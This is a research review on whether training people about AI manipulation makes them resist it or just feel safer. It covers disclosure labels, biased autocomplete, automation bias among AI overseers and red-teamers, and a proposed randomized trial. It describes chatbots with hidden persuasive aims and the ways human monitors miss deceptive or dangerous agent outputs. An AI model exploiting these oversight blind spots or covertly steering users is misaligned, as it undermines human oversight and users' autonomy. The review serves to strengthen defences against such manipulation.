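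People who rely on labels could be worse off when labels are missing if they assume an unlabeled reply is safe. Smith and colleagues raise a related concern, the "protective honeypot", in which users may feel safe to keep talking because the interface points out manipulation, when the best thing to do is leave. Some employees in the phishing interviews similarly mistook the training page for a security feature that had stopped an attack. The trial required at least seven messages, so it could not show whether labels encourage people to leave or to stay.

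At the end, Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden goal to everyone, and trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. The reveal showed people who had moved towards that goal that they were vulnerable. Smith and colleagues could usefully have asked them then how far they thought the next chatbot would move them, since people can distrust AI without doubting their own ability to resist it.

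### Labels that say only "AI"

Some laws and proposed laws require much simpler labels. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires those who publish certain AI-generated content to label it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

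The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total effect. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw the AI label accepted it. The results were similar across political parties, education levels and experience with AI, but older people responded less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label.

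One reason may be that the label identified who wrote the message but gave readers no reason to discount it. The label even described the AI as an expert. The message didn't hide its aim, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors, so readers who judged it by its content were not making a mistake. The experiment shows that these labels don't protect people from persuasion, but it didn't test them against messages that were false or hid their aim.

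Gallegos and colleagues also measured participants' confidence in their views of the policy, and the labels made no difference to it. Participants did not rate how well they could resist an AI's arguments.

Earlier research on such labels was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. In another, people considered the source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use its advice. These results may be compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who point out that people's ratings of political messages do not reliably show how much the messages persuade them. Someone who calls an AI's argument weak may therefore wrongly believe that it did not influence her.

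A label that discloses a chatbot's aim seems to do better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. This fits the older research on warnings, in which knowing about the intention to persuade was enough to produce resistance. The experiment measured people's attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 and whether they afterwards thought the conversation had been manipulative, but not how well they expected to resist the next one.

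### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

Knowing about a bias does not always help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) on writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. Participants wrote a short essay on a public issue while an AI offered phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers had instructed the AI to favour one side.

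In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who received AI suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards that view. Reading the same arguments in a list before writing had a weaker effect. An earlier experiment with 1,506 people found that a biased assistant could shift opinions about social media (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023).

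Most users did not notice any of this. The majority called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Some of them were probably right, since the half-point shift is an average, but they can't all have been. If one user in five had admitted to being influenced, and only those users had shifted, each would have had to shift more than two points on a five-point scale to produce the average. It is far more likely that many people shifted without knowing it. People who think an assistant has never influenced them have little reason to expect that the next one will.

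The second experiment tested whether a warning would reduce the AI's influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some AI users before the task that the AI was biased, and others straight afterwards. Both groups' opinions moved towards the AI's side as much as those of users who weren't told.

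This looks like a clear case of people failing to resist an influence they know about. Wilson and Brekke's account suggests that users who had learned the assistant was biased would still see nothing to correct if they believed, as most users in these experiments did, that it had not affected them. Telling them about the bias afterwards came too late for them to argue back, and it gave them no evidence of how far their views had moved.

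The kind of influence probably also matters. Warnings help people prepare arguments against someone else's message, but these users were writing an argument of their own. Williams-Ceci suggests they might adjust their opinion to match what they had written, infer their opinion from the text in front of them, or find the arguments for one side easier to recall. In each case the persuasion comes partly from the user's own words, which few people think to guard against. Naaman calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

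Advance warnings about AI can help. The few sentences that Orchinik and Rand gave people offered some protection against political persuasion. But a user who reads a warning, feels prepared and then changes her opinion as much as everyone else is arguably worse off than one who never read it, because she has a new reason to trust the opinion she ends up with.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that help may need to come in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions. The success of the DISARM labels is consistent with that idea but doesn't establish it, because besides appearing in the moment, the labels named specific tactics and a hidden goal. They also applied to a chatbot that argued with people, not to a tool that finished their sentences. To test whether timing matters, researchers could give the same information to some users before they write and to others beside each suggestion.

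### AI literacy and self-assessment

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found signs that people who know a lot about AI judge themselves less accurately when they use it. In the study, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. They got 13.0 right on average but believed they had got 16.5 right. Before starting, they had predicted 16.0, so working through the problems did not bring their estimate closer to their actual score. Most reported relying heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

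Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). They thought they had solved more problems than others, but they had not. Their confidence was also no better a guide to which of their answers were right. The correlation explains only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and Fernandes and colleagues call such correlations small and advise caution. Overestimation had no reliable connection with two other kinds of AI literacy, the ability to appraise AI critically and the ability to apply it.

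The finding doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Participants rated their own AI literacy, so the correlation could come from people with a generally high opinion of themselves overrating both their knowledge and their performance. Participants were also solving reasoning problems with ChatGPT's help, not resisting attempts to persuade them.

Using AI may not have been the main cause of the overestimation either. Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people, in which they offered a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI. People with AI overestimated their score by 3.8 problems, and people without it by 3.9. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 learners, people underestimated their scores on a six-point test by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points, whether or not they had practised with an AI assistant.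 The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, as Moore and Healy's work on easy and hard quizzes would suggest.

The LLMimic trial is better evidence on whether teaching people about AI inflates their confidence, because it assigned the lesson at random. The lesson raised self-rated literacy without clearly raising perceived resistance, which suggests that the two need not rise together. But LLMimic mostly taught people how language models work. A course that had people practice spotting manipulative tactics, and praised them for each one they caught, might have a different effect on how safe they felt.

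## Red-teamers and people who oversee AI

Red-teamers get that kind of practice at work. They spend long stretches trying to make AI systems misbehave, and they succeed when they find a failure. Some overseers supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides this work into monitoring agents in real time, steering them, and auditing what they did afterwards. Other overseers rate a model's answers during training. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, developers use such ratings to improve the model, so systematic errors in people's judgment can end up in it.

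Red-teamers and overseers usually know more about AI than ordinary users do, and their work requires them to be suspicious. But they spend far more time with the systems, so even a slight influence has many chances to affect them. Overseers also have to reach a verdict even when they feel unsure, whereas a user can end the conversation.

They also often don't learn what they missed. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful, and rejects 30 of the 50. The other 20 look just like the harmless outputs she approved, and nobody will tell her about one unless it causes visible damage. Otherwise, she knows only about the 30 she caught, although she missed 40% of the harmful outputs.

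No published trial seems to have given red-teamers or overseers awareness training and then measured how far an AI could manipulate them or how well they expected to resist. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people checked an AI's work or took its advice. In most of these experiments the AI was mistaken rather than manipulative, so any conclusions about training red-teamers or overseers are inferences.

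### Attacking a model and noticing its influence

A red-teamer learns which inputs make a model misbehave, but to resist manipulation she would need to know how the model's outputs affect her. Suppose she tries 40 times to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, and it refuses each time with patient, sensible reasons. She then stops and reports that the model is robust. She may be right, or the chatbot's manner may have persuaded her to stop too early, and her skill at attacking models won't help her tell which.

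Red-teamers who set out to provoke manipulation know it is coming, and they often ask the model to aim it at an imaginary customer or voter. They learn what manipulation looks like to an observer, but not how they would respond if a model they trusted slanted its account of a test result.

Some earlier findings also suggest that skill at manipulating people carries over poorly to detecting manipulation. Independent tests have not confirmed that producing misinformation in *Bad News* makes players better at telling true news from false, and the researchers who labelled tactics for the DISARM trial often disagreed about where they occurred. None of these people were professional red-teamers, who have far more practice.

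That practice could help in other ways. Someone who has watched models lie fluently may trust them less, and someone who has written hidden instructions for a chatbot knows that others can do the same. The risk is that success at fooling models could make red-teamers feel hard to fool themselves. They see at once when an attack works, so they have good reason to feel confident about attacking, but that confidence could spread to resisting manipulation. In the experiment on synthetic faces and voices, people's confidence carried over from one task to the other although their skill did not.

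### Whether expertise protects

Kukucka and colleagues (2017) surveyed forensic examiners and found that they saw bias in their colleagues more than in themselves, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. The survey measured what examiners believed, not how biased they were. But it suggests that a professional duty to be objective doesn't by itself make people suspicious of their own judgment.

Programming skill seems to help people oversee AI coding agents more than experience with agents does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. Some of the code contained silent defects, which were harder to spot than the blatant ones in other tasks. Participants fixed the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. People who rated themselves better at Python programming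 oversaw the agent more effectively, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

With only 36 participants, the study was possibly too small to detect a modest benefit of experience with AI. Still, the pattern makes sense, because spotting bad code requires knowing what good code looks like. Courses on AI manipulation mostly teach people about AI, which may help an overseer less than knowing the subject she is checking.

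Subject knowledge has limits too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier research in which simple methods of oversight had seemed to work. They suggest that people succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. As models improve, overseers will know better than the model on fewer questions.

Experts also defer to AI in their own fields. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses did not reliably recognise when an AI's predictions about patients were wrong. The researchers think this happened because the AI's help changed how the nurses reasoned,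 not because the nurses made too little effort or consciously left the work to the AI. Such a change would be hard for the nurses to notice.

Experts who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a response bias (*c*) of about 0.7, so the experts could tell good ratings from bad ones to some extent but leaned strongly towards accepting the AI's ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

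The experts changed 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. These low figures aren't a failure in themselves, because keeping one's own rating can be the correct response to a bad suggestion. But an employer who looked only at the final ratings would see little sign of the AI errors the experts had noticed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it leads people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Overseers face this risk with the AI they are checking and with any second AI they use to help check it.

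*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied the second situation, using 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Some people answered alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group answered the question in parts, and Gemini filled in the parts where its confidence was high. At least three people judged each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

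The table shows how often the human answer was correct, separately for questions the model got right on its own and questions it got wrong. The figures for the first group are approximate because they are calculated from the other published results.

| Condition | Model wrong | Model right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
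| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With parts filled in by Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 of the questions wrong. People working alone answered about 500 of those correctly, while people with its help answered about 280. Overall accuracy hardly changed because its help made people more accurate on the questions it got right. But an overseer is most useful where the model is wrong, and an employer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop there.

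People working alone judged the dangerous plans correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those with Sonnet's help and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. Because help lowered accuracy on dangerous plans but raised it on safe ones, it may mainly have made people more willing to approve plans.

Sonnet's three answers often included the correct one. On questions about whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Shi and colleagues had hidden which answer Sonnet preferred, so people weren't just following its ranking. Either Sonnet's rationales for wrong answers were more convincing, or its mistakes were ones that people tend to make too.

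People with Gemini's help also reported higher confidence in their answers. Some of that confidence was justified, since they were two points more accurate overall, but they were much less accurate on the questions where Gemini was wrong. They rated their confidence in individual answers, not in their ability to resist an AI's influence.

These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the difference. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show whether they assigned people at random. The model's answers in the table also came from separate runs, so on some questions the help that people saw may have been better or worse than the table implies. The participants were online workers, some of whom may have taken the task less seriously than a professional overseer would.

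Help can also distract overseers from what they are supposed to look for. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, in which dividing questions into parts failed completely as a way to detect deception. The parts dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

### Wrong advice and higher confidence

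In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice that is almost always wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because their model nearly always got these wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each got six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

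Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Participants rated it from 0 to 100 after each question. Half of them gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| Group in the third experiment | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
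| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without AI or payment, people's average confidence nearly matched the share of questions they got right. With AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. The comparison is rough, because a confidence rating is not quite a probability and people also rated the questions they declined, but these problems can't reasonably explain the whole gap.

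Across all the experiments that scored answers, people who had AI but no payment got 9.2% right, against 27.5% for those without AI. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers, or answers they could have worked out, for the AI's wrong ones.

Payment helped a little. When money was at stake in the third experiment, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't, and got more answers right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, and unpaid participants declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI. Overseers whose software shows an AI's verdict by default are in a similar position.

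The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for overseers, since few overseers work with an AI that is wrong nearly every time. The model also had no hidden aim, so people were responding to mistakes, not manipulation. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how models fail would make them more willing to admit they don't know. Even if it did, many overseers couldn't say they were unsure if their only options were to approve or reject. Letting them pass a case on as undecided would at least allow them to act on their doubts.

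A general warning that a model makes mistakes may not be enough for people to identify which answers are wrong. Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and then tested two simple ways of helping them check its answers. Neither improved accuracy overall. In one experiment, people did better on the model's wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides. In the other, people who searched for evidence online became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

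### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers to limit the harm from high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system.

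Article 14 does not yet apply. High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed most of their obligations shortly before that date. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into other products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

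A regulator enforcing the duty concerning automation bias can check whether a manual mentions the bias, but not whether an overseer has it in mind when she approves her two-hundredth case of the day. Even if she does, awareness might not protect her. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased didn't reduce its influence on them, and Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that their model was sometimes wrong. Reading the manual could make an overseer feel that she had dealt with the problem, although nobody has tested this.

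*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as primarily a matter of how an organisation works, and only then of what appears on a screen. Overseers must know that they may override the system, and doing so must not harm their careers, as it could if their employer judged them by how many cases they completed. They need information about the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and their training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. An employer could make most of these changes without relying on overseers to notice their own bias.

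The same book points out that nobody can approve each action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Overseers have to review a record of what the agent did, often after reading the agent's own account of its work. If that account slants their view, they can't tell which parts of the record to reread just by remembering that automation bias exists.

### Safeguards that do not depend on self-monitoring

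One safeguard is to have overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A randomised trial published in September 2026 tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who chose teaching plans and justified them. One group recorded a judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. The AI's recommendation was misleading in six of the 12 cases each person worked through. The researchers counted an answer as correct if both the plan and the reason matched the experts' choice.

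When the recommendation was misleading, people who had judged first had 1.91 times the other group's odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). For example, if the other group had answered 40% correctly, the group that judged first would have answered about 56% correctly. Those who judged first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation completely (odds ratio 0.40).

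When the recommendation was good, the odds ratio was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). This could be due to chance, but judging first may have made people miss some good advice. An overseer might accept that risk, because her job is to catch the AI's mistakes. The trial measured accuracy, not confidence, and its participants were trainees working on short written cases.

Wilson and Brekke argued that people can't correct for an influence without knowing its direction and size, and judging first also addresses part of that problem. If an overseer rates a plan's danger at 7 out of 10, then lowers it to 3 after reading the AI's explanation, she can see how far her rating moved. The explanation may have been right, but she or a colleague now has a reason to check it. The method helps less if the AI chose or summarised the evidence, since it could then influence her before she records her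 first rating.

The AI could also supply evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Explanations that accompany a verdict help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which such explanations increased over-reliance, though they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was much easier than solving the problem alone.

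A second reader can catch what the first one missed, provided that they don't make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The overseer in the earlier example missed 20 of 50 harmful outputs, so her *m* is 0.4. If a second reader were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss 16%, or eight of the 50. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about 15, and the second reader would catch only about five that the first missed. Rejecting every output that either reader objects to would also block more harmless ones.

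The second reader should therefore differ from the first and should not see the first reader's verdict. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with either model's at about 0.41, so a person would add more to a model's judgment than a second model would. Two people who consult the same AI may lose some of this advantage, because its help seems to make their errors more like its own.

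Additional readers can make answers much more accurate. For one set of factual questions, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven judgments per question from people working alone and only about three from people with AI help. The unassisted answers became accurate enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help, until the researchers removed the extra votes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 already requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

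These safeguards don't show overseers how often they are wrong. An employer could do that by planting known errors among the outputs they review, as the EduPanel researchers did, and then showing them which ones they missed. Similar tests with simulated phishing emails have had mixed results as training, but planted errors would give overseers feedback that their ordinary work lacks, such as that they caught 12 of 20. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because catching 19 of 20 obvious fakes could make an overseer overconfident.

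## How to measure whether training causes overconfidence

To measure whether training causes overconfidence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive training or not, then compare how much an AI influences each group with how much that group expected to be influenced. An overseer's score on planted errors can't show this. Nobody seems to have run this kind of randomized trial on AI manipulation, though earlier studies have tried out most of its parts.

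### Predicted and actual change on the same scale

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, showed how to compare how much people think their views have changed with how much they actually changed. In their first study, 65 students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later they read an article against gun control, rated the statements again, and recalled what they had thought before reading it. They also did this on behalf of their classmates. In the second study, some of the 87 students read an article defending fossil fuels and the rest read nothing, so the difference between the two groups measures the actual change.

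| Topic | Actual change | Change seen in oneself | Change seen in classmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The students were roughly right about how much their classmates' views had changed but missed most of the change in their own. They seem to have remembered their old views as closer to their new ones than they really were.

All these figures come from the same rating scale. Douglas and Sutton also asked directly how much the article would influence the students and their classmates. In the first study, the answers were essentially uncorrelated with the scale results (−0.06). After they reworded the question to specify a direction, the correlation was 0.40.

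Douglas and Sutton asked about change after the fact, whereas a trial of training needs predictions.

### Why nobody can observe one person's susceptibility

Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 40, talks to a chatbot that secretly favours it, and then rates it at 52. She might have given a higher rating anyway, because she had thought about the policy more or put the slider in a slightly different place. Researchers can't tell, because they never see the rating she would have given without the conversation.

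People's ratings move in ways that an AI's arguments can't easily explain. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 22% of responses showed no change in belief, and 19% showed a change in the opposite direction from the AI's stance. These figures don't show that a fifth of people are immune to AI, or that another fifth do the opposite of what it argues for.

Random assignment solves the problem for groups. If one group has a manipulative conversation and a similar group has a neutral one, the neutral group shows how much ratings would have drifted anyway:

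susceptibility = average shift after the manipulative conversation − average shift after the neutral one

If the averages were 14 and 2 points, the chatbot would have moved people by an average of 12 points. If people had predicted 5, the overconfidence gap would be 7 points. Researchers could tell that the group was overconfident, but not which members were.

The neutral conversation also guards against a flaw in some existing trials. Smith and colleagues had participants choose among the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and the chatbot then tried to raise that belief. People who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one next time, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the 15-point shift among users without labels. The comparison between users with and without labels is still fair, because both groups chose topics in the same way. Orchinik and Rand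 raise a similar concern about their own experiments, in which the chatbot usually argued against the participant's initial view.

### The lessons and the conversations

A few days before the trial, participants would rate a dozen statements, mixed in with unrelated questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers would then randomly pick one statement per person, skipping any rated close to 0 or 100, because someone who starts at 95 can move up only five points.

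Next they would randomly assign each participant to one of three lessons. The first is the course on AI manipulation. The second is the same course with demonstrated vulnerability, in which people see that they have just been fooled. The third is an unrelated lesson, which should not mention AI, unlike the comparison video in the LLMimic trial. All three should take equally long, so the demonstration in the second has to replace some of the explanation.

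Telling someone that their rating rose by 12 points doesn't prove that a chatbot fooled them, for the reason just given. The demonstration would be more convincing if it used a task with a right answer, such as choosing between two phone contracts when the chatbot recommends the one that costs more for the same service.

After the lesson comes a conversation, also assigned at random:

- A manipulative chatbot hides its aim and uses false urgency, slanted evidence or similar tactics to promote a poorly supported claim.
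- An honest chatbot states its aim and gives accurate reasons for a well-supported claim.
- A neutral chatbot discusses something unrelated.

A good course should reduce the shift caused by the manipulative chatbot without changing the shift caused by the honest one. Orchinik and Rand's warning cut belief change by about half, but every chatbot in their experiments tried to persuade people to abandon or change a view, so the warning may have weakened good arguments as well. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which is mildly reassuring.

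Participants should be free to leave the conversation, since leaving may be the wisest response to manipulation. Those who leave should still give a final rating, or the results will omit some of the most cautious people. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of the group that got no warning dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two groups that did. Those differences could be due to chance, but larger differences could distort the results.

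Lying to participants is easier to justify if the lies can't hurt them later. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, food supplements and non-profit organisations in their studies, and ended with a debriefing that included a comprehension quiz.

### Belief, choice and recognition

After the conversation, participants would rate the statement again and then make a choice that costs them something, such as investing part of their bonus. The choice is needed because beliefs predict actions poorly. In the first study of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A course could therefore protect people's beliefs but not their actions, or the reverse.

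A recognition test would come last, because asking people to look for manipulation earlier would alert them to it. Participants would sort passages by whether they came from manipulative or honest conversations. From their answers, researchers can calculate d′, which measures how well participants tell the two apart, and *c*, which measures how readily they call any passage manipulative.

Several weeks later, the researchers would test everyone again without warning, using techniques the course did not cover. They could follow the model of Velez and colleagues, whose participants had four weeks to get used to an everyday chatbot before it began to argue for anything. But opportunities to persuade seldom arose naturally, so a follow-up that waited for them would need an enormous number of people. Researchers could instead invite participants to what looks like a separate study, if participants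 had agreed at the outset to be contacted later and to learn the purpose only afterwards.

Debriefing people after the first conversation would spoil this follow-up, because it would show everyone that they are vulnerable, including the people who were supposed to get no demonstration. The researchers could debrief everyone at the end instead, which is acceptable only if the topics are harmless. Alternatively, some people could take the lesson but skip the first conversation, making the follow-up their first test.

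### Questions that change the answers

People who are asked how much a manipulative chatbot would sway them learn that they may be about to talk to one. Researchers call this kind of problem measurement reactivity. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* mentions an early example, in which interviewing people about whether they intended to vote changed how likely they were to vote.

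The average effect of such questions is small but uncertain. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an effect of 0.06 across 43 randomised studies, and −0.02 in the six that had published their plans in advance. Belief shifts have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so 0.24 would be nearly 6 points and 0.06 about 1.4. Neither review covered persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's results are a more direct reason to worry, because if a few sentences about AI's motives can halve belief change, a question that mentions a manipulative chatbot might have a similar effect.

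Because the trial compares group averages, the researchers can ask one random set of people in each lesson group for predictions and give the conversation to a different set. They could also ask a few people in the second set to predict beforehand, to see whether being asked changes how much the conversation shifts them.

The predictors should estimate both their own shift and the average shift of others who took the same lesson. If trained people expect to move 1 point and expect their classmates to move 8, the course may have convinced them that manipulation works on other people but not on them.

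Paying people for accurate predictions would encourage them to take the task seriously, but those who also had the conversation could change their answers to match their predictions. Anyone who had predicted a shift of 1 point could earn the bonus by moving the slider 1 point. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes a similar problem. Students in Moscow earned an extra mark if they predicted their exam grade to within three points. In the last exam of the year, many predicted a grade near the pass mark of 25, where the extra mark could save them from failing. Researchers could avoid this problem by paying only for predictions about other people.

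Participants may also guess the trial's purpose and try to help, since anyone who has just taken a course on resisting AI knows which result its teachers would like. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large this effect can be by changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, their limits on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They consider that modest, but with a standard deviation of 24 points it is about 3 points, as much as a good course might achieve. However, when Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told people the purpose of five well-known survey experiments, the results hardly changed.

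The safest course is to make the lesson and the conversation look like separate studies, as Pronin and Kugler did with their article on introspection. The researchers could also tell a small extra group that they hope to see resistance, and measure how much its ratings change. The wish to please the researchers should distort choices involving real money less than ratings, because participants could lose money by acting on it.

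### Regression to the mean

Sorting people after the trial by how far they moved would almost certainly make the most susceptible appear the most overconfident, even if nobody was overconfident.

If a chatbot moves everyone by exactly 10 points and everyone predicts 10, nobody is overconfident. But if the measured shifts also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 24 points, the quarter of people with the largest measured shifts would average about 40 points and seem to have underestimated their susceptibility by 30. The quarter with the smallest would average about −20 and seem to have overestimated it by 30. This is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme scores are partly due to luck that people can't predict.

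Psychologists have argued for two decades about what causes the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, attributed it to regression to the mean combined with people's general tendency to think they are better than average. Magnus and Peresetsky point to the limits of the scale. A student who scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high, and one who scores 5 has little room to guess too low. Their model, which contains only random errors and these limits, reproduced the pattern in the predictions of 665 students without assuming that weak students lack insight.

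David Dunning disagrees. In The Psychologist, he cites research that sorted students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by their scores on the test they were predicting. The effect was smaller but still present. His critics, in a reply published by the British Psychological Society, maintain that statistical artefacts produce the pattern.

A trial of training can use Dunning's remedy whichever side is right. Researchers could sort people by their shift in one conversation and compare their predictions with their shift in another, since luck in the first would not carry over to the second. A questionnaire would be a weak substitute for measuring shifts in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion were only 3.9 percentage points more likely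 to be persuaded. Participants should also be able to predict a negative shift, because otherwise those who expect almost no shift can err in only one direction.

The main comparison needs no sorting at all. Random variation largely cancels out when researchers compare the averages of large, randomly assigned groups.

### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if an effect of a given size exists, four out of five such trials would detect it. With a 5% two-sided test, an estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. For two groups, this gives:

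people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation of belief shifts in the DISARM trial was 25.0 without labels and 22.6 with them, so 24 is a reasonable estimate for planning a new trial. Detecting a 3-point difference between trained and untrained people would take 2 × (2.8 × 24 / 3)², or about 1,004 people in each group. Three points is fairly optimistic, since Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the shift by 1.8 points in one experiment and by 3.2 to 3.5 in the other. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,258 people per group.

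To find out whether a course reduces the effect of manipulation more than that of honest argument, researchers must compare two differences:

(untrained − trained, manipulative chatbot) − (untrained − trained, honest chatbot)

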